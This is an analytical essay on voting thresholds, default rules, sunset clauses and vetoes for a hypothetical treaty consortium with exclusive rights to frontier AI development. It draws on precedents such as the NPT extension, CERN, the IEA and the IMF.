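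At the International Energy Agency (IEA), which oil-importing countries set up in 1974, what happens when no vote passes depends on how much oil the group has lost. Under the *Agreement on an International Energy Program*, if the group loses at least 7 percent of its oil supply, each country must cut consumption by 7 percent and share the available oil. The agency's secretariat decides whether a loss has reached that level. A committee and then the Governing Board review the finding, and within about eight days the measures are confirmed unless a special majority of the Board stops them. When the secretariat finds that the shortage has fallen below the 7 percent level, the measures end unless a special majority keeps them going.

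Stopping the measures takes 60 percent of the combined votes and the support of 23 of the 30 countries listed in the agreement. Each country has three basic votes, and another 100 votes are divided according to oil consumption. The United States has 45 of the 190 votes, so it can neither stop the measures alone nor prevent the others from stopping them. Any eight countries can keep the measures running, including eight of the nine that consume too little oil to have any consumption votes. If the Board does stop the measures, an ordinary majority can reverse that decision at any time.

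After an initial ten years, the agreement itself stays in force by default until the Board ends it by an ordinary majority, which takes 60 percent of the combined votes and half of the basic votes cast. A treaty can therefore continue indefinitely without giving its largest member a veto over ending it.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) makes a default even harder to override. Under its *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*, a government that requests a panel to hear its complaint gets one no later than the second meeting where the request is on the agenda, unless the members decide by consensus not to set one up. Consensus means that no member present formally objects, so the complaining government can always get its panel by objecting to that decision. Under an ordinary consensus rule, the accused government could block the panel by objecting.

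If a consortium adopted this "reverse consensus" for renewals, exclusivity would continue unless every member agreed to end it, so even the smallest member could preserve it. If exclusivity instead ended unless every member agreed to renew it, that same member could end it. Every member has a veto under both rules, so the default alone determines whether the veto benefits members who want to keep exclusivity or those who want to end it.

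### The extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 resembles an exclusive consortium in that it lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids its other members to acquire them. It came into force in 1970 for an initial 25 years. A conference then had to decide, by a majority of the parties, whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. *Multilateral Diplomacy and the NPT* (Dhanapala 2005), an account by the president of that conference, emphasises that the members met to decide how long to extend the treaty, not whether to extend it. The treaty gave them no option of letting it lapse.

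The approaching deadline gave states without nuclear weapons some leverage. The United States stopped insisting on a right to leave a planned nuclear test ban after ten years, and Britain and France gave up their demand to be allowed to test in exceptional circumstances. Just before the conference opened in April 1995, the nuclear powers also produced a Security Council resolution on security assurances. Dhanapala considers the American decision on testing crucial but sees little other progress before the conference. He describes the nuclear powers' approach as a "lowest cost strategy".

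At the conference, Canada's proposal for an indefinite extension had 111 sponsors among the 178 parties, more than the 90 needed for a majority. Indonesia and thirteen others proposed 25-year periods, with a new conference at the end of each. Mexico proposed an indefinite extension with further commitments. Dhanapala thinks this attracted many of Canada's sponsors, so the result of a three-way vote was uncertain.

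The members never held that vote. According to the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995), Dhanapala said that a majority existed and asked whether anyone objected to adopting the decisions without a vote, and nobody did. The decision extends the treaty indefinitely "as a majority exists" for doing so (United Nations, 1995). Malaysia then told the meeting that there was no consensus and that a secret ballot would have produced a different result. It said an indefinite extension gave the nuclear powers a "carte blanche". It had supported the 25-year periods because they would have given members a recurring legal basis for reviewing those powers' record on disarmament.

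In return, the other members obtained a stronger review process, a list of disarmament goals that included completing the test-ban negotiations by September 1996, and a resolution on the Middle East. *The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell, 2020) describes these as a package deal, but the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, notes that states disagreed over whether the extension was conditional on the other decisions. *A subtle call to greatness* (Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, 2025) says that the extension was unconditional, and that the United States used arm-twisting and divide-and-rule tactics against a majority that wanted to tie it to disarmament. That majority is hard to demonstrate given the 111 sponsors, though the interest in Mexico's proposal suggests that many states would have preferred conditions.

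The members can still criticise the nuclear powers at the review conferences every five years, but they can no longer threaten to limit the next extension. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) reports that the 2026 conference ended in deadlock, as those of 2015 and 2022 had. According to an opinion article from InDepthNews (2026), a late draft dropped a statement that indefinite extension did not mean indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. The permanent extension may not have caused the deadlocks, since two of the four review conferences before 1995 also failed, and Goodman blames the latest failure on a dispute over Iran.

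The NPT shows that a sunset clause can disappear the first time members use it. If a simple majority could make an AI monopoly permanent at its first renewal, the founders' promise of a temporary monopoly would last only until that vote. A treaty could prevent this by limiting each extension to a fixed term, say three years at most, and requiring every member's consent to change that limit.

### What each default does to bargaining

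If exclusivity continues by default, the members that want it to end must persuade or pay those that can block opening. Suppose the threshold is 67 percent and member A has enough votes to block. Exclusivity is worth 10 units a year to A, while each of the other three members loses 4 units a year from it. The others would gain 12 units a year from opening but would have to offer A at least 10 of them for its consent. A can wait for a better offer because it collects its 10 units a year in the meantime.

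If exclusivity expires by default, A needs two of the others to renew it. Each would want at least 4 units for its vote, so A would give them at least 8 and keep no more than 2. The choice of default alone is therefore worth at least 8 units a year to A. A founder in A's position might accept a lower threshold in return for automatic continuation, as long as the threshold still gave it a veto.

A sunset clause favours the members that would do best if exclusivity lapsed, and these may include a large funder. If A had enough data centres and companies to lead the field by itself, it could threaten to let exclusivity lapse unless the others gave it more votes or a larger share of the profits. D might have to agree, because it would otherwise lose its only access to frontier AI. The United States, which has most of the world's AI compute, could make such a threat more credibly than New Zealand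 could. A sunset clause therefore limits a large funder only if that funder depends on the monopoly.

The threat could also go wrong if each side held out until the last day, expecting the other to give in. Exclusivity would then end even though every member preferred some form of renewal. Exclusivity could also end through inaction. If American consent to a renewal needed an act of Congress, a delay like those that have held up IMF reforms for years would open AI development on the expiry date, even if Congress had never considered whether this was safe. A treaty with a sunset clause would need to let governments renew exclusivity without new legislation, or start the renewal process early enough for legislatures to act.

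Members will be tempted to avoid this danger with short extensions, like those the IMF's Board has granted for the latest quota increase. If a consortium's board could extend exclusivity for six months at a time by simple majority, a member with just over half the votes could prolong the monopoly indefinitely, even if formal renewal required two-thirds. The founders could allow only one extension and require the same majority as for renewal. They could also copy the NAB's requirement to decide a year before expiry, so that members would have time to prepare inspections and licences if they failed to agree.

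A fixed expiry date would also give outside companies a reason to buy chips and hire researchers in advance, and to lobby against renewal once they had done so. They would have less reason to invest if exclusivity continued until an unpredictable vote, but few competitors might be ready when the vote came.

### Should opening need the higher bar?

The main argument for making opening difficult is that members cannot recall model weights once people have copied them, whereas if they keep exclusivity too long, they can still end it the next year. A high threshold for opening, with exclusivity continuing by default, would make opening too early less likely.

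This argument can be strong even when opening looks beneficial on average. Suppose opening would be worth 100 units if outside development is safe and would cost 300 if it is not, and members put the chance of safety at 80 percent. On average, opening now is worth

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20.

If members wait a year, they lose 10 units of benefit, but suppose they find out whether outside development is safe. They would open only if it was, so waiting is worth

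0.8 × 90 = 72.

Waiting is much better here because members learn from it. If they learned nothing and opened anyway, the delay would reduce the average value from 20 to 12. The argument therefore depends on the consortium doing research that helps settle the question and sharing the results with the voting members.

It also assumes that members can still end exclusivity after they have waited. A long monopoly might make that impossible. The consortium or its leading member could become too powerful for the others to oppose, and potential competitors could lose the staff and equipment they would need. If *q* is the chance that a year's delay makes the monopoly permanent, and a permanent monopoly is as bad as unsafe opening, then waiting is worth

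(1 − *q*) × 72 − *q* × 300 = 72 − 372*q*.

This falls below 20 when *q* exceeds about 14 percent. With that much risk, members should open now, even though they might be releasing something dangerous. The figures are invented, but they show why members can't decide based only on the fact that opening is irreversible.

A release would almost certainly be permanent, though the harm that would follow is less certain. Whether a monopoly would be permanent is also less certain, because it depends on politics. The NPT offers some evidence that it would be, since the nuclear powers turned a 25-year arrangement into a permanent one and still have their weapons. But many other members want the treaty's limits on the spread of nuclear weapons, so it has not survived simply because the nuclear powers imposed it. The risk of a permanent AI monopoly would probably depend on how far the consortium had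 advanced. It might be small while members were still building data centres and large once the consortium had AGI.

Among the forms of opening, the irreversibility argument is strongest for releasing weights and weakest for a one-year licence under inspection. A single 85 percent threshold for both would let the largest funders veto cautious experiments that might provide the evidence needed for the larger decision.

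A related objection to sunset clauses is that they could open AI development without anyone having judged it safe. But the treaty could keep some restrictions after exclusivity expires. Outside developers could apply for licences, while unlicensed training would remain illegal and any release of the consortium's weights would still need a supermajority. The members would therefore still control who trained frontier systems after the consortium's monopoly ended.

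### Staged opening, falling thresholds and technical triggers

The founders could arrange opening in stages and match the threshold and the default to each step.

| Step | Possible threshold | If members do not agree |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing one training run for a year | one half | no licence |
| Renewing that licence | one half | the licence expires |
| Keeping exclusivity for another three years | two thirds | licensing replaces exclusivity |
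| Releasing weights | 85 percent | the weights stay secret |

In the four-member consortium, B, C and D could license an outside developer without A. A could end exclusivity by refusing to renew it, but could not preserve it alone. Any one of A, B or C could stop a release of weights. The main weakness is that members with a simple majority could issue so many licences that the monopoly ended well before the renewal vote. To prevent this, the treaty would need to limit the number or size of licensed runs and require more than a simple majority to change that limit.

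A threshold that falls with time would let exclusivity continue by default but could make vetoes temporary. Intelsat used a modest version of this idea, reducing the votes needed for some decisions after 60 days without agreement. Suppose ending an AI consortium's exclusivity takes 85 percent of the votes at first, and the threshold falls by 5 percentage points a year until it reaches 55. If *w* is between 15 and 45, a member with *w* percent of the votes can block opening alone for

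(*w* − 15) ÷ 5 years.

C would have a veto for one year, B for two and A for five. After five years B, C and D, with 60 percent of the votes between them, could open AI development over A's opposition, so A could demand less for its consent as that date approached. But A could make its veto permanent by acquiring more votes. If reinvested profits raised its share from 40 to 47 percent, the others would hold only 53 percent, below even the final threshold of 55. The schedule would therefore need protection from changes in voting weights as well as from amendment.

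A falling threshold does not depend on whether the technology has become safer. If an AI treaty followed the IEA's approach, a technical body could start the opening once outside developers had met a published safety standard, unless members voted to suspend the opening. But governments can measure a 7 percent loss of oil far more easily than the safety of a general-purpose AI system, and companies could train systems to pass the tests without making them safe. Under the IEA agreement, if the secretariat refuses to find a shortage, any member can take the question to the Governing Board, which can make the finding itself by an ordinary majority. An AI treaty would need a similar way to challenge a refusal, and also a way to challenge a premature finding of safety.

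The IEA requires a broad majority to suspend its measures because the greater danger in an oil shortage is that governments fail to respond. For AI, a false finding of safety could be disastrous, so the first suspension of opening should be easy to obtain, but repeated suspensions could become harder. Suppose members with one third of the votes could suspend opening for six months, a second six months required half the votes, and every later period required two thirds. In the four-member consortium, A could suspend opening alone at first, but would need one partner after six months and two after a year. This would give a government with real evidence of danger time to present it to the others, while making a government that only wanted to protect its profits keep finding allies.

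## Whether the largest funders should hold a veto, and rules that limit it

Sunset clauses and falling thresholds limit how long a veto can preserve exclusivity. The founders would have to decide whether their largest contributors should have a veto at all. Defenders of a funder veto argue that large contributors will not join if others can outvote them, have the most at stake, and will judge well when to end exclusivity.

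### Would large contributors refuse to join?

A World Bank executive director from a rich country asked Vestergaard and Wade, "Since when do the customers control a bank?" Several of their other interviewees doubted that high-income countries would accept a minority of the votes in a bank they had built and largely funded for 80 years.

In a staff paper on its own governance, the IMF (2009) gives a more careful version of the argument. It says that members gave the IMF authority over them in exchange for special majorities. In the 1970s, for example, members let the IMF keep the gold they had paid in, partly because selling it would take 85 percent of the votes. A government might likewise hand over chips and researchers to an AI consortium only if the others could not dispose of the results without its consent.

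The European physics laboratory CERN is the best example of large funders accepting an equal vote. Under its *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), members pay in proportion to national income but have one vote each. Germany, France, Britain and Italy all joined on those terms.

Forty years later, two of them, Germany and Britain, objected. In June 1994, CERN (1994) reported that 17 of its 19 members had voted to build the Large Hadron Collider, but that these two were not yet ready to. The British minister Baroness Blatch told the House of Lords that four countries paid 70 percent of CERN's funds, yet ten countries that together paid 8 percent could vote to raise spending (Hansard, 1994). The convention required two thirds of the members voting to adopt a budget, so those ten could not have passed one alone if every member had voted. Germany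 and Britain also wanted an extra payment from France and Switzerland, which host the laboratory.

The members approved the collider that December. On the same day, they agreed that the main financial recommendations would need the support of a majority of members that together paid 70 percent of the budget (CERN 1994). They also held Germany's contribution at 22.5 percent until the end of 1998. The timing suggests that Germany and Britain gave their approval partly in return for these concessions.

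The rules in CERN (2022) still include the contribution test. They require budget recommendations to have the support of two thirds of the members voting, 70 percent of the contributions of those present and 51 percent of all contributions. In CERN's *2026 annual contributions*, Germany pays 20.4 percent, Britain 15.1, France 13.0 and Italy 9.6. If every member attends, blocking a recommendation under the contribution test takes members who pay more than 30 percent of the total. No country can do that alone, but Germany could do it with Britain or France, and barely with Italy.

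Even this joint veto is partly informal, because the test applies in the Finance Committee, which advises the council. The council could overrule the committee by a vote in which each member has equal weight. But CERN's *Draft Council Resolution on an Additional Double Majority Procedure*, which proposed extending the test to most other financial decisions, notes that the council had not contradicted the committee.

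CERN shows that large funders will sometimes join without weighted votes. When they asked for more protection, they sought control over spending and accepted a form of it that none of them could use alone. But CERN's treaty cannot change unless every member accepts the amendment, so every member, from Germany to the smallest, has always had a veto over the terms of membership. CERN is therefore a precedent for giving members equal votes on running a laboratory, but a weaker one for letting them outvote a large funder on changes to the treaty.

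The United States may be less flexible than CERN's members. Nordquist and Christoph (2024), in *Governance Reform of the Bretton Woods Institutions*, expect opposition in Congress to any reform that would remove the American veto at the IMF and World Bank. Vestergaard and Wade, who criticise the Bank's voting system, also think the Trump administration might accept a larger Chinese share only if the United States kept its veto.

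A veto does not guarantee that a funder will stay, however, or prevent it from threatening to leave to get something more. Project 2025, the Heritage Foundation's plan for the Trump administration, called on the United States to leave both the IMF and the World Bank, where it has a veto. Vestergaard and Wade read this as a threat meant to bring the Bank closer to American foreign policy at a lower cost.

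A funder veto seems easiest to defend when it covers shared assets that the funder helped pay for, such as the IMF's gold. A government that has paid for a model has a reasonable claim to be asked before the others release the model's weights. Ending the ban on outside training is different, because it lets other people use their own chips. The funder might reply that competition would destroy the value of its investment just as surely as giving the model away. The members could meet that objection by agreeing to repay part of its contribution if they ended exclusivity before a certain date.

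Funders have some power even without a veto, because they can refuse to pay. In 2024 Germany's research ministry said it could not afford its expected share of CERN's next collider, €4–5 billion of about €16 billion, according to Research Professional News' *After Germany lambasts plan from Europe’s nuclear research organisation*. That put the project in doubt even though Germany has only one vote. Refusing to pay would be less useful to a funder that wanted to preserve an AI monopoly, because depriving the consortium of money would not bring back the ban on outside developers.

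### Do they have the most at stake?

Blatch's complaint about the ten small contributors was fair for a budget vote, in which the largest contributors stand to lose the most money. But in a vote on exclusivity, members could lose other things besides money.

Buira writes in *The Governance of the International Monetary Fund* that no industrial country had borrowed from the IMF since the late 1970s, so its members had split into creditors and debtors. The creditors held most of the votes and wanted to lend little, on strict conditions. The debtors had to accept those conditions, which could cover wages, taxes and pensions. Buira concedes that borrowers also tend to defend their short-term interests, so giving them control would not have made the IMF impartial.

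Members can also disagree about what counts as a contribution. Vestergaard and Wade report that when the World Bank negotiated a new formula for its shares in 2016, rich countries got credit for donations to the Bank's fund for the poorest countries. Developing countries asked for similar credit for the interest they had paid on their loans, but the majority of shareholders refused.

Nordquist and Christoph would give extra votes to the countries most exposed to a decision. They suggest that an IMF proposal on climate policy should need 55 percent of the ordinary votes and 65 percent of the votes of the countries with the lowest emissions, because many of those countries do little to cause climate change but suffer most from it. Exposure would be harder to measure in an AI consortium, because opening AI development too early could harm every country, including those outside the consortium,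 while countries without a share in the monopoly might lose the most if it opened too late.

Even a funder's purely financial stake can differ from the size of its contribution. Suppose A pays $40 billion from an economy of $30 trillion, and D pays $15 billion from an economy of $1 trillion. A has contributed 0.13 percent of its annual output and D 1.5 percent, so losing the money would hurt D more.

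If the largest funder did have the most at stake, that would justify giving it more votes. A veto would need a further argument, because a voting threshold high enough to create one in effect counts the funder's stake twice. Buira reports that developing countries have argued that weighted votes at the IMF already favour the industrial countries, so special majorities should not be needed as well.

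### Would they judge the timing well?

The largest funder might be better placed than most members to notice a danger, because it would probably have many of the best researchers and would suffer heavily if outside development went wrong. According to the IMF's staff paper, the Fund's founders wanted special majorities as a safeguard against "hasty and unwarranted action" on far-reaching questions.

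But a member that profits from exclusivity has a reason to demand too much evidence of safety. Suppose again that the members together gain 100 units from opening if outside development is safe and lose 300 if it isn't. Leaving aside the value of waiting to learn more, they gain on average from opening if the chance of safety, *p*, satisfies

100*p* − 300(1 − *p*) > 0,

which means that *p* must exceed 75 percent. Now suppose that A receives 40 percent of both the benefit and the harm, but would also lose 20 units of monopoly profit. It gains from opening only if

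40*p* − 120(1 − *p*) − 20 > 0,

so *p* must exceed 87.5 percent. If its lost profit were 40 units or more, A would never gain from opening, even if everyone knew that outside development was safe.

Military advantage would have the same effect. If exclusivity gave A's armed forces better systems than its rivals had, A would see the loss of that lead as a reason not to open, though other members might welcome it. CERN's founders removed both motives by ruling out military work and requiring the laboratory to make its results generally available. An AI consortium could ban military work, but it couldn't publish everything and remain exclusive.

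Large funders can also be too eager to open the market. If A's own companies stood to gain 20 units from entering, A would favour opening whenever *p* exceeded 62.5 percent. At Intelsat, the largest member eventually pushed for competition. Buira thinks the power of the main creditors impaired the IMF's objectivity. In the 1990s the IMF pressed developing countries to open their markets to foreign capital, despite the Mexican crisis of 1994 and 1995, and it conceded doubts only well after the Asian crisis of 1997 and 1998. This counts against the idea that large funders are naturally cautious, though it doesn't prove that a different distribution of votes would have produced better policy.

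A veto holder also does not have to defend its judgment. Buira recalls board discussions in which directors from a major industrial country would not engage with an argument they might lose. They listened and then said their position had not changed.

A defender who drops the claim about good judgment can still argue that opening should be difficult, because a premature opening is harder to reverse than a wrongful veto. But this argument gives no reason to prefer a veto for the largest funder to one for the smallest member, or to a rule that lets any two or three members block.

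### Lower thresholds and second majorities

Limits on a veto would affect negotiations even if the consortium rarely held a formal vote. IMF staff point out that members reach consensus "in the shadow" of the voting rules, because opponents who know they can't block a proposal usually offer their support in return for concessions.

The table applies several limits to the four-member consortium.

| Rule | Voting weights of A, B, C and D | Who blocks alone at 67 percent | Who blocks alone at 85 percent |
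|---|---|---|---|
| Votes by contribution | 40, 25, 20, 15 | A | A, B, C |
| The same, and three of the four members must agree | 40, 25, 20, 15 | A | A, B, C |
| Cap of 30 percent, with the excess going to the others | 30, 29.2, 23.3, 17.5 | nobody | everybody |
| Square roots of contributions | 32.2, 25.4, 22.7, 19.7 | nobody | everybody |
| A may not vote | 0, 41.7, 33.3, 25 | B, C | B, C, D |
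| Either the weighted threshold or three of the four members | 40, 25, 20, 15 | nobody | nobody |

Lowering the voting threshold is the simplest way to keep a member with a small share of the votes from blocking a decision. A member with 17 percent of the votes loses its veto once the threshold falls to 83 percent. In 2009 a committee under Trevor Manuel, then South Africa's finance minister, proposed lowering the IMF's threshold from 85 percent to between 70 and 75 percent, which would have ended the American veto. A United Nations commission led by the economist Joseph Stiglitz also wanted to remove effective vetoes over amendments.

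The IMF's staff point out that lowering the threshold would require an amendment, and therefore American consent. A lower threshold would also weaken every other group that can gather 15 percent of the votes, including developing countries.

A member with more than half the votes can veto any decision that requires at least half of them, because the other members can't reach that threshold on their own. The United States would have 72 percent of the votes if they were proportional to compute, and 52 percent under Forethought's draft treaty. If that draft lowered its threshold for major decisions from two thirds to one half, the United States could still block them and could also pass them alone.

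A double majority requires a minimum number of members as well as a minimum share of votes, so it can give more members the power to block but can't take that power from anyone. In the four-member consortium, requiring three members to agree makes no difference at 67 or 85 percent, because every coalition with that many votes already includes at least three members. At 51 percent, it would stop A from passing a proposal with only one partner.

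CERN and the Global Environment Facility (GEF), which finances environmental projects in developing countries, both adopted double majorities in 1994. CERN's members had equal votes, and it added a test based on contributions to protect its funders. The GEF's members restructured it after developing countries had called for an end to World Bank-style weighted voting, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 5–9 February 2024* (2024). In a formal vote, a proposal now needs a majority of the GEF's members as well as a majority by contributions. Of the 32 seats on the GEF's council, developing countries hold 16, developed countries 14, and central and eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union 2 (GEF 2024). The council normally decides by consensus, so the double majority mainly ensures that neither donors nor recipients can ignore the other group.

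Even proposing a double majority at the World Bank can be awkward. Vestergaard and Wade report that when a Western executive director did so in a newspaper article, the authorities at home rebuked the director, asking, "Why upset the Americans?" The IMF's staff think that a double majority could matter more in practice to many countries than their quotas do.

Founders could remove a veto by adding a second majority requirement and lowering the weighted threshold. If opening the monopoly required 51 percent of the votes and the support of three of the four members, any three could pass it and no single member could block it. Nordquist and Christoph's climate rule has a similar design. Its weighted threshold of 55 percent is far too low to give the United States a veto, and its test among low emitters protects countries with few votes.

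Another method is to let a proposal pass either by weighted vote or by a count of members, as Intelsat did after 1973. In the four-member consortium, B, C and D could then end exclusivity because they are three of the four members, even if they fell short of the weighted threshold. This prevents a veto by a funder of any size, including one with 72 percent of the votes. But in a large consortium, many small contributors could outvote the members that paid for nearly everything, which Blatch objected to at CERN. The founders could require the members using the second route to hold at least half of the weighted votes, but any member with more than half would then regain its veto.

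### Caps and square roots

A cap limits a member's voting weight regardless of what it pays. Intelsat capped voting weight at 40 percent. If the four-member consortium capped A at 30 percent and divided A's other ten points among B, C and D in proportion to their contributions, no member could block a proposal alone under a 67 percent threshold. Passing a proposal would take the votes of any three members, so A, with 30 percent, would have no more power than D, with 17.5 percent.

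The treaty would need to specify what happens to the votes above the cap. If they lapsed, A would have 30 of the remaining 90 votes, or 33.3 percent. The others would have 66.7 percent, just short of a 67 percent threshold, so A would keep its veto.

At an 85 percent threshold, the cap makes matters worse, because even the three largest members together have only 82.5 percent of the votes, so every decision needs unanimity. In any consortium with fewer than seven members, an 85 percent threshold gives at least one member a veto, because at least one must hold a sixth or more of the votes, which is more than 15 percent.

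A cap also makes votes more expensive for the member it restrains. A would pay 40 units for 30 percent of the votes, while the others would pay 60 for 70 percent, so each of A's votes would cost over one and a half times as much as theirs. If A cut its payment to match the others' price per vote, it would pay 25.7 units, and the consortium's budget would shrink by 14.3 percent. CERN's convention instead lets the council cap what any member must pay towards a programme. An AI consortium that capped payments instead of votes would depend less on its largest funder but would need to find the missing money elsewhere.

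Square-root weights reduce large differences without a fixed limit. Each member's votes are in proportion to the square root of its contribution:

voting weight = √(member's contribution) ÷ the sum of all members' square roots.

A's weight is 6.32 ÷ 19.67, or 32.2 percent. As with the cap, no funder can block alone at a 67 percent threshold, but every funder can at 85 percent. A could cheaply regain its veto at 67 percent by raising its contribution from 40 units to just over 43, which would lift its weight above 33 percent if the others paid the same as before.

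In 1946 Lionel Penrose proposed weighting each country's votes in a world assembly by the square root of its population. Poland proposed the same rule for the Council of the European Union in 2007, but the other governments rejected it. Under certain assumptions, the rule gives citizens of large and small countries equal influence. That reasoning doesn't extend to money, so weighting votes by the square root of contributions is only a convenient compromise.

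The choice of a square root is arbitrary, which would leave room for bargaining. A square root raises each contribution to the power 0.5, and if the founders used 0.6 instead, A would have 33.7 percent of the votes and a veto at the 67 percent threshold. The IMF's first quota formula came about in much this way. According to Buira, the American official Harry Dexter White told the economist Raymond Mikesell roughly which quotas the four main wartime allies should have, and Mikesell then built a formula to produce them.

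Under square-root voting, members can also gain votes by splitting up. If A could join as two members that each paid 20 units, together they would have 40.1 percent of the votes. The United States could hardly do that, but the European Union could choose whether to join as one member or many.

Square-root weighting might be a workable compromise for a very large funder. If only the nine founders in Forethought's draft treaty had votes, and the eight allies held equal stakes, the United States would have 78 percent of the vote. Square-root weights would reduce its share to about 40 percent. It could still veto major decisions, but it would need partners to pass one and could no longer raise the limit on outside training by itself. Removing its veto as well would require capping its vote at one third, and the other eight would then all have to agree to outvote it.

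Vestergaard and Wade suggest two further rules for the World Bank. A member's share should not differ by more than 20 percent from what the Bank's formula implies, and large shareholders should have to pay at least their proportionate part of each new round of funding for the poorest countries. An AI consortium with both rules would reduce the voting weight of a founder that had stopped contributing. A founder that kept paying would keep its veto, but the rules would stop it from paying less while keeping that veto, as the United States has done at the IMF.

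### Recusal

A treaty could also bar members from voting on exclusivity if they profit from it, but every member with equity would profit to some extent. If the treaty excluded only members whose profits exceeded a set amount, members would argue over the accounts. The treaty would also have to exclude members whose companies were waiting to enter the market, since those members would profit if it opened.

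Recusal can also create new vetoes. Without A, the other three hold 41.7, 33.3 and 25 percent of the remaining votes, so at a 67 percent threshold B and C could each block alone. If the treaty instead measured the threshold against all votes, as the IMF does for special majorities, A's absence would count as a vote against. The other three have only 60 percent of the total, so they could never end exclusivity.

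Governments have seldom agreed to recuse themselves from votes in which they have an interest. Under the UN Charter, a party to a dispute must abstain when the Security Council votes on settling it peacefully, but the Council's members have rarely applied this rule. CERN requires the chair of its Finance Committee to step aside over a conflict of interest, but the chair is not allowed to represent a country. CERN generally does the reverse with member states, letting them vote on a programme's affairs only if they take part in that programme or in another that the matter directly affects.

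Recusal would work better for narrow decisions about one country, such as a penalty for training above the limit. Forethought's draft would let the United States block such a penalty against itself. The treaty could instead exclude the accused member from the vote and calculate the threshold from the other members' votes.

### A separate finding on safety

Members could also ask a panel of experts whether outside development was safe enough, and then vote on whether they wanted it. If the panel found that it was and published that finding before the vote, a member that opposed outside development would have to dispute the finding or admit to another reason.

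CERN has long separated its scientific and political decisions. Its Scientific Policy Committee judges the merit of proposed research, its Finance Committee deals with money, and the council makes the final decision. According to CERN's website, the scientific committee's members elect most of their new colleagues, and the council appoints them for scientific eminence without regard to nationality. When Germany and Britain held up the collider in 1994, they said they supported it and that their objections were financial, so the other members knew what they had to negotiate.

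The effect on a funder's veto would depend on how the treaty linked the finding to the vote. If opening needed both a favourable finding and 67 percent of the votes, A would keep its veto and the panel could block opening too. Alternatively, a favourable finding could lower the threshold, for example from 85 percent of the votes to 51 percent. A could then block opening alone until the panel made a favourable finding. After that, B, C and D could end exclusivity together, and A would need a partner to stop them.

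This would give the largest funder a strong reason to influence the panel. Buira finds it "inconceivable" that the interests of the countries with the largest quotas do not influence the IMF's staff. Members could appoint the panel with one vote each and give its experts fixed terms, so that no funder could remove them for an unwelcome finding. The experts would also need access to the consortium's models and to outside laboratories. If A hosted the data centres, it could delay a finding by restricting that access. The treaty would therefore have to let the panel report any obstruction and, if it continued, let the other members vote at the lower threshold.

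A published finding might also help members that are afraid to oppose the largest funder. One executive director at the World Bank often argues that the Bank is too American. He told Vestergaard and Wade that African directors thank him for this but are afraid to say it themselves, because their countries depend on the Bank's goodwill. Members that depended on A for computing power might be just as reluctant to vote against it, but doing so would be easier if they could cite a panel that A had helped to set up.
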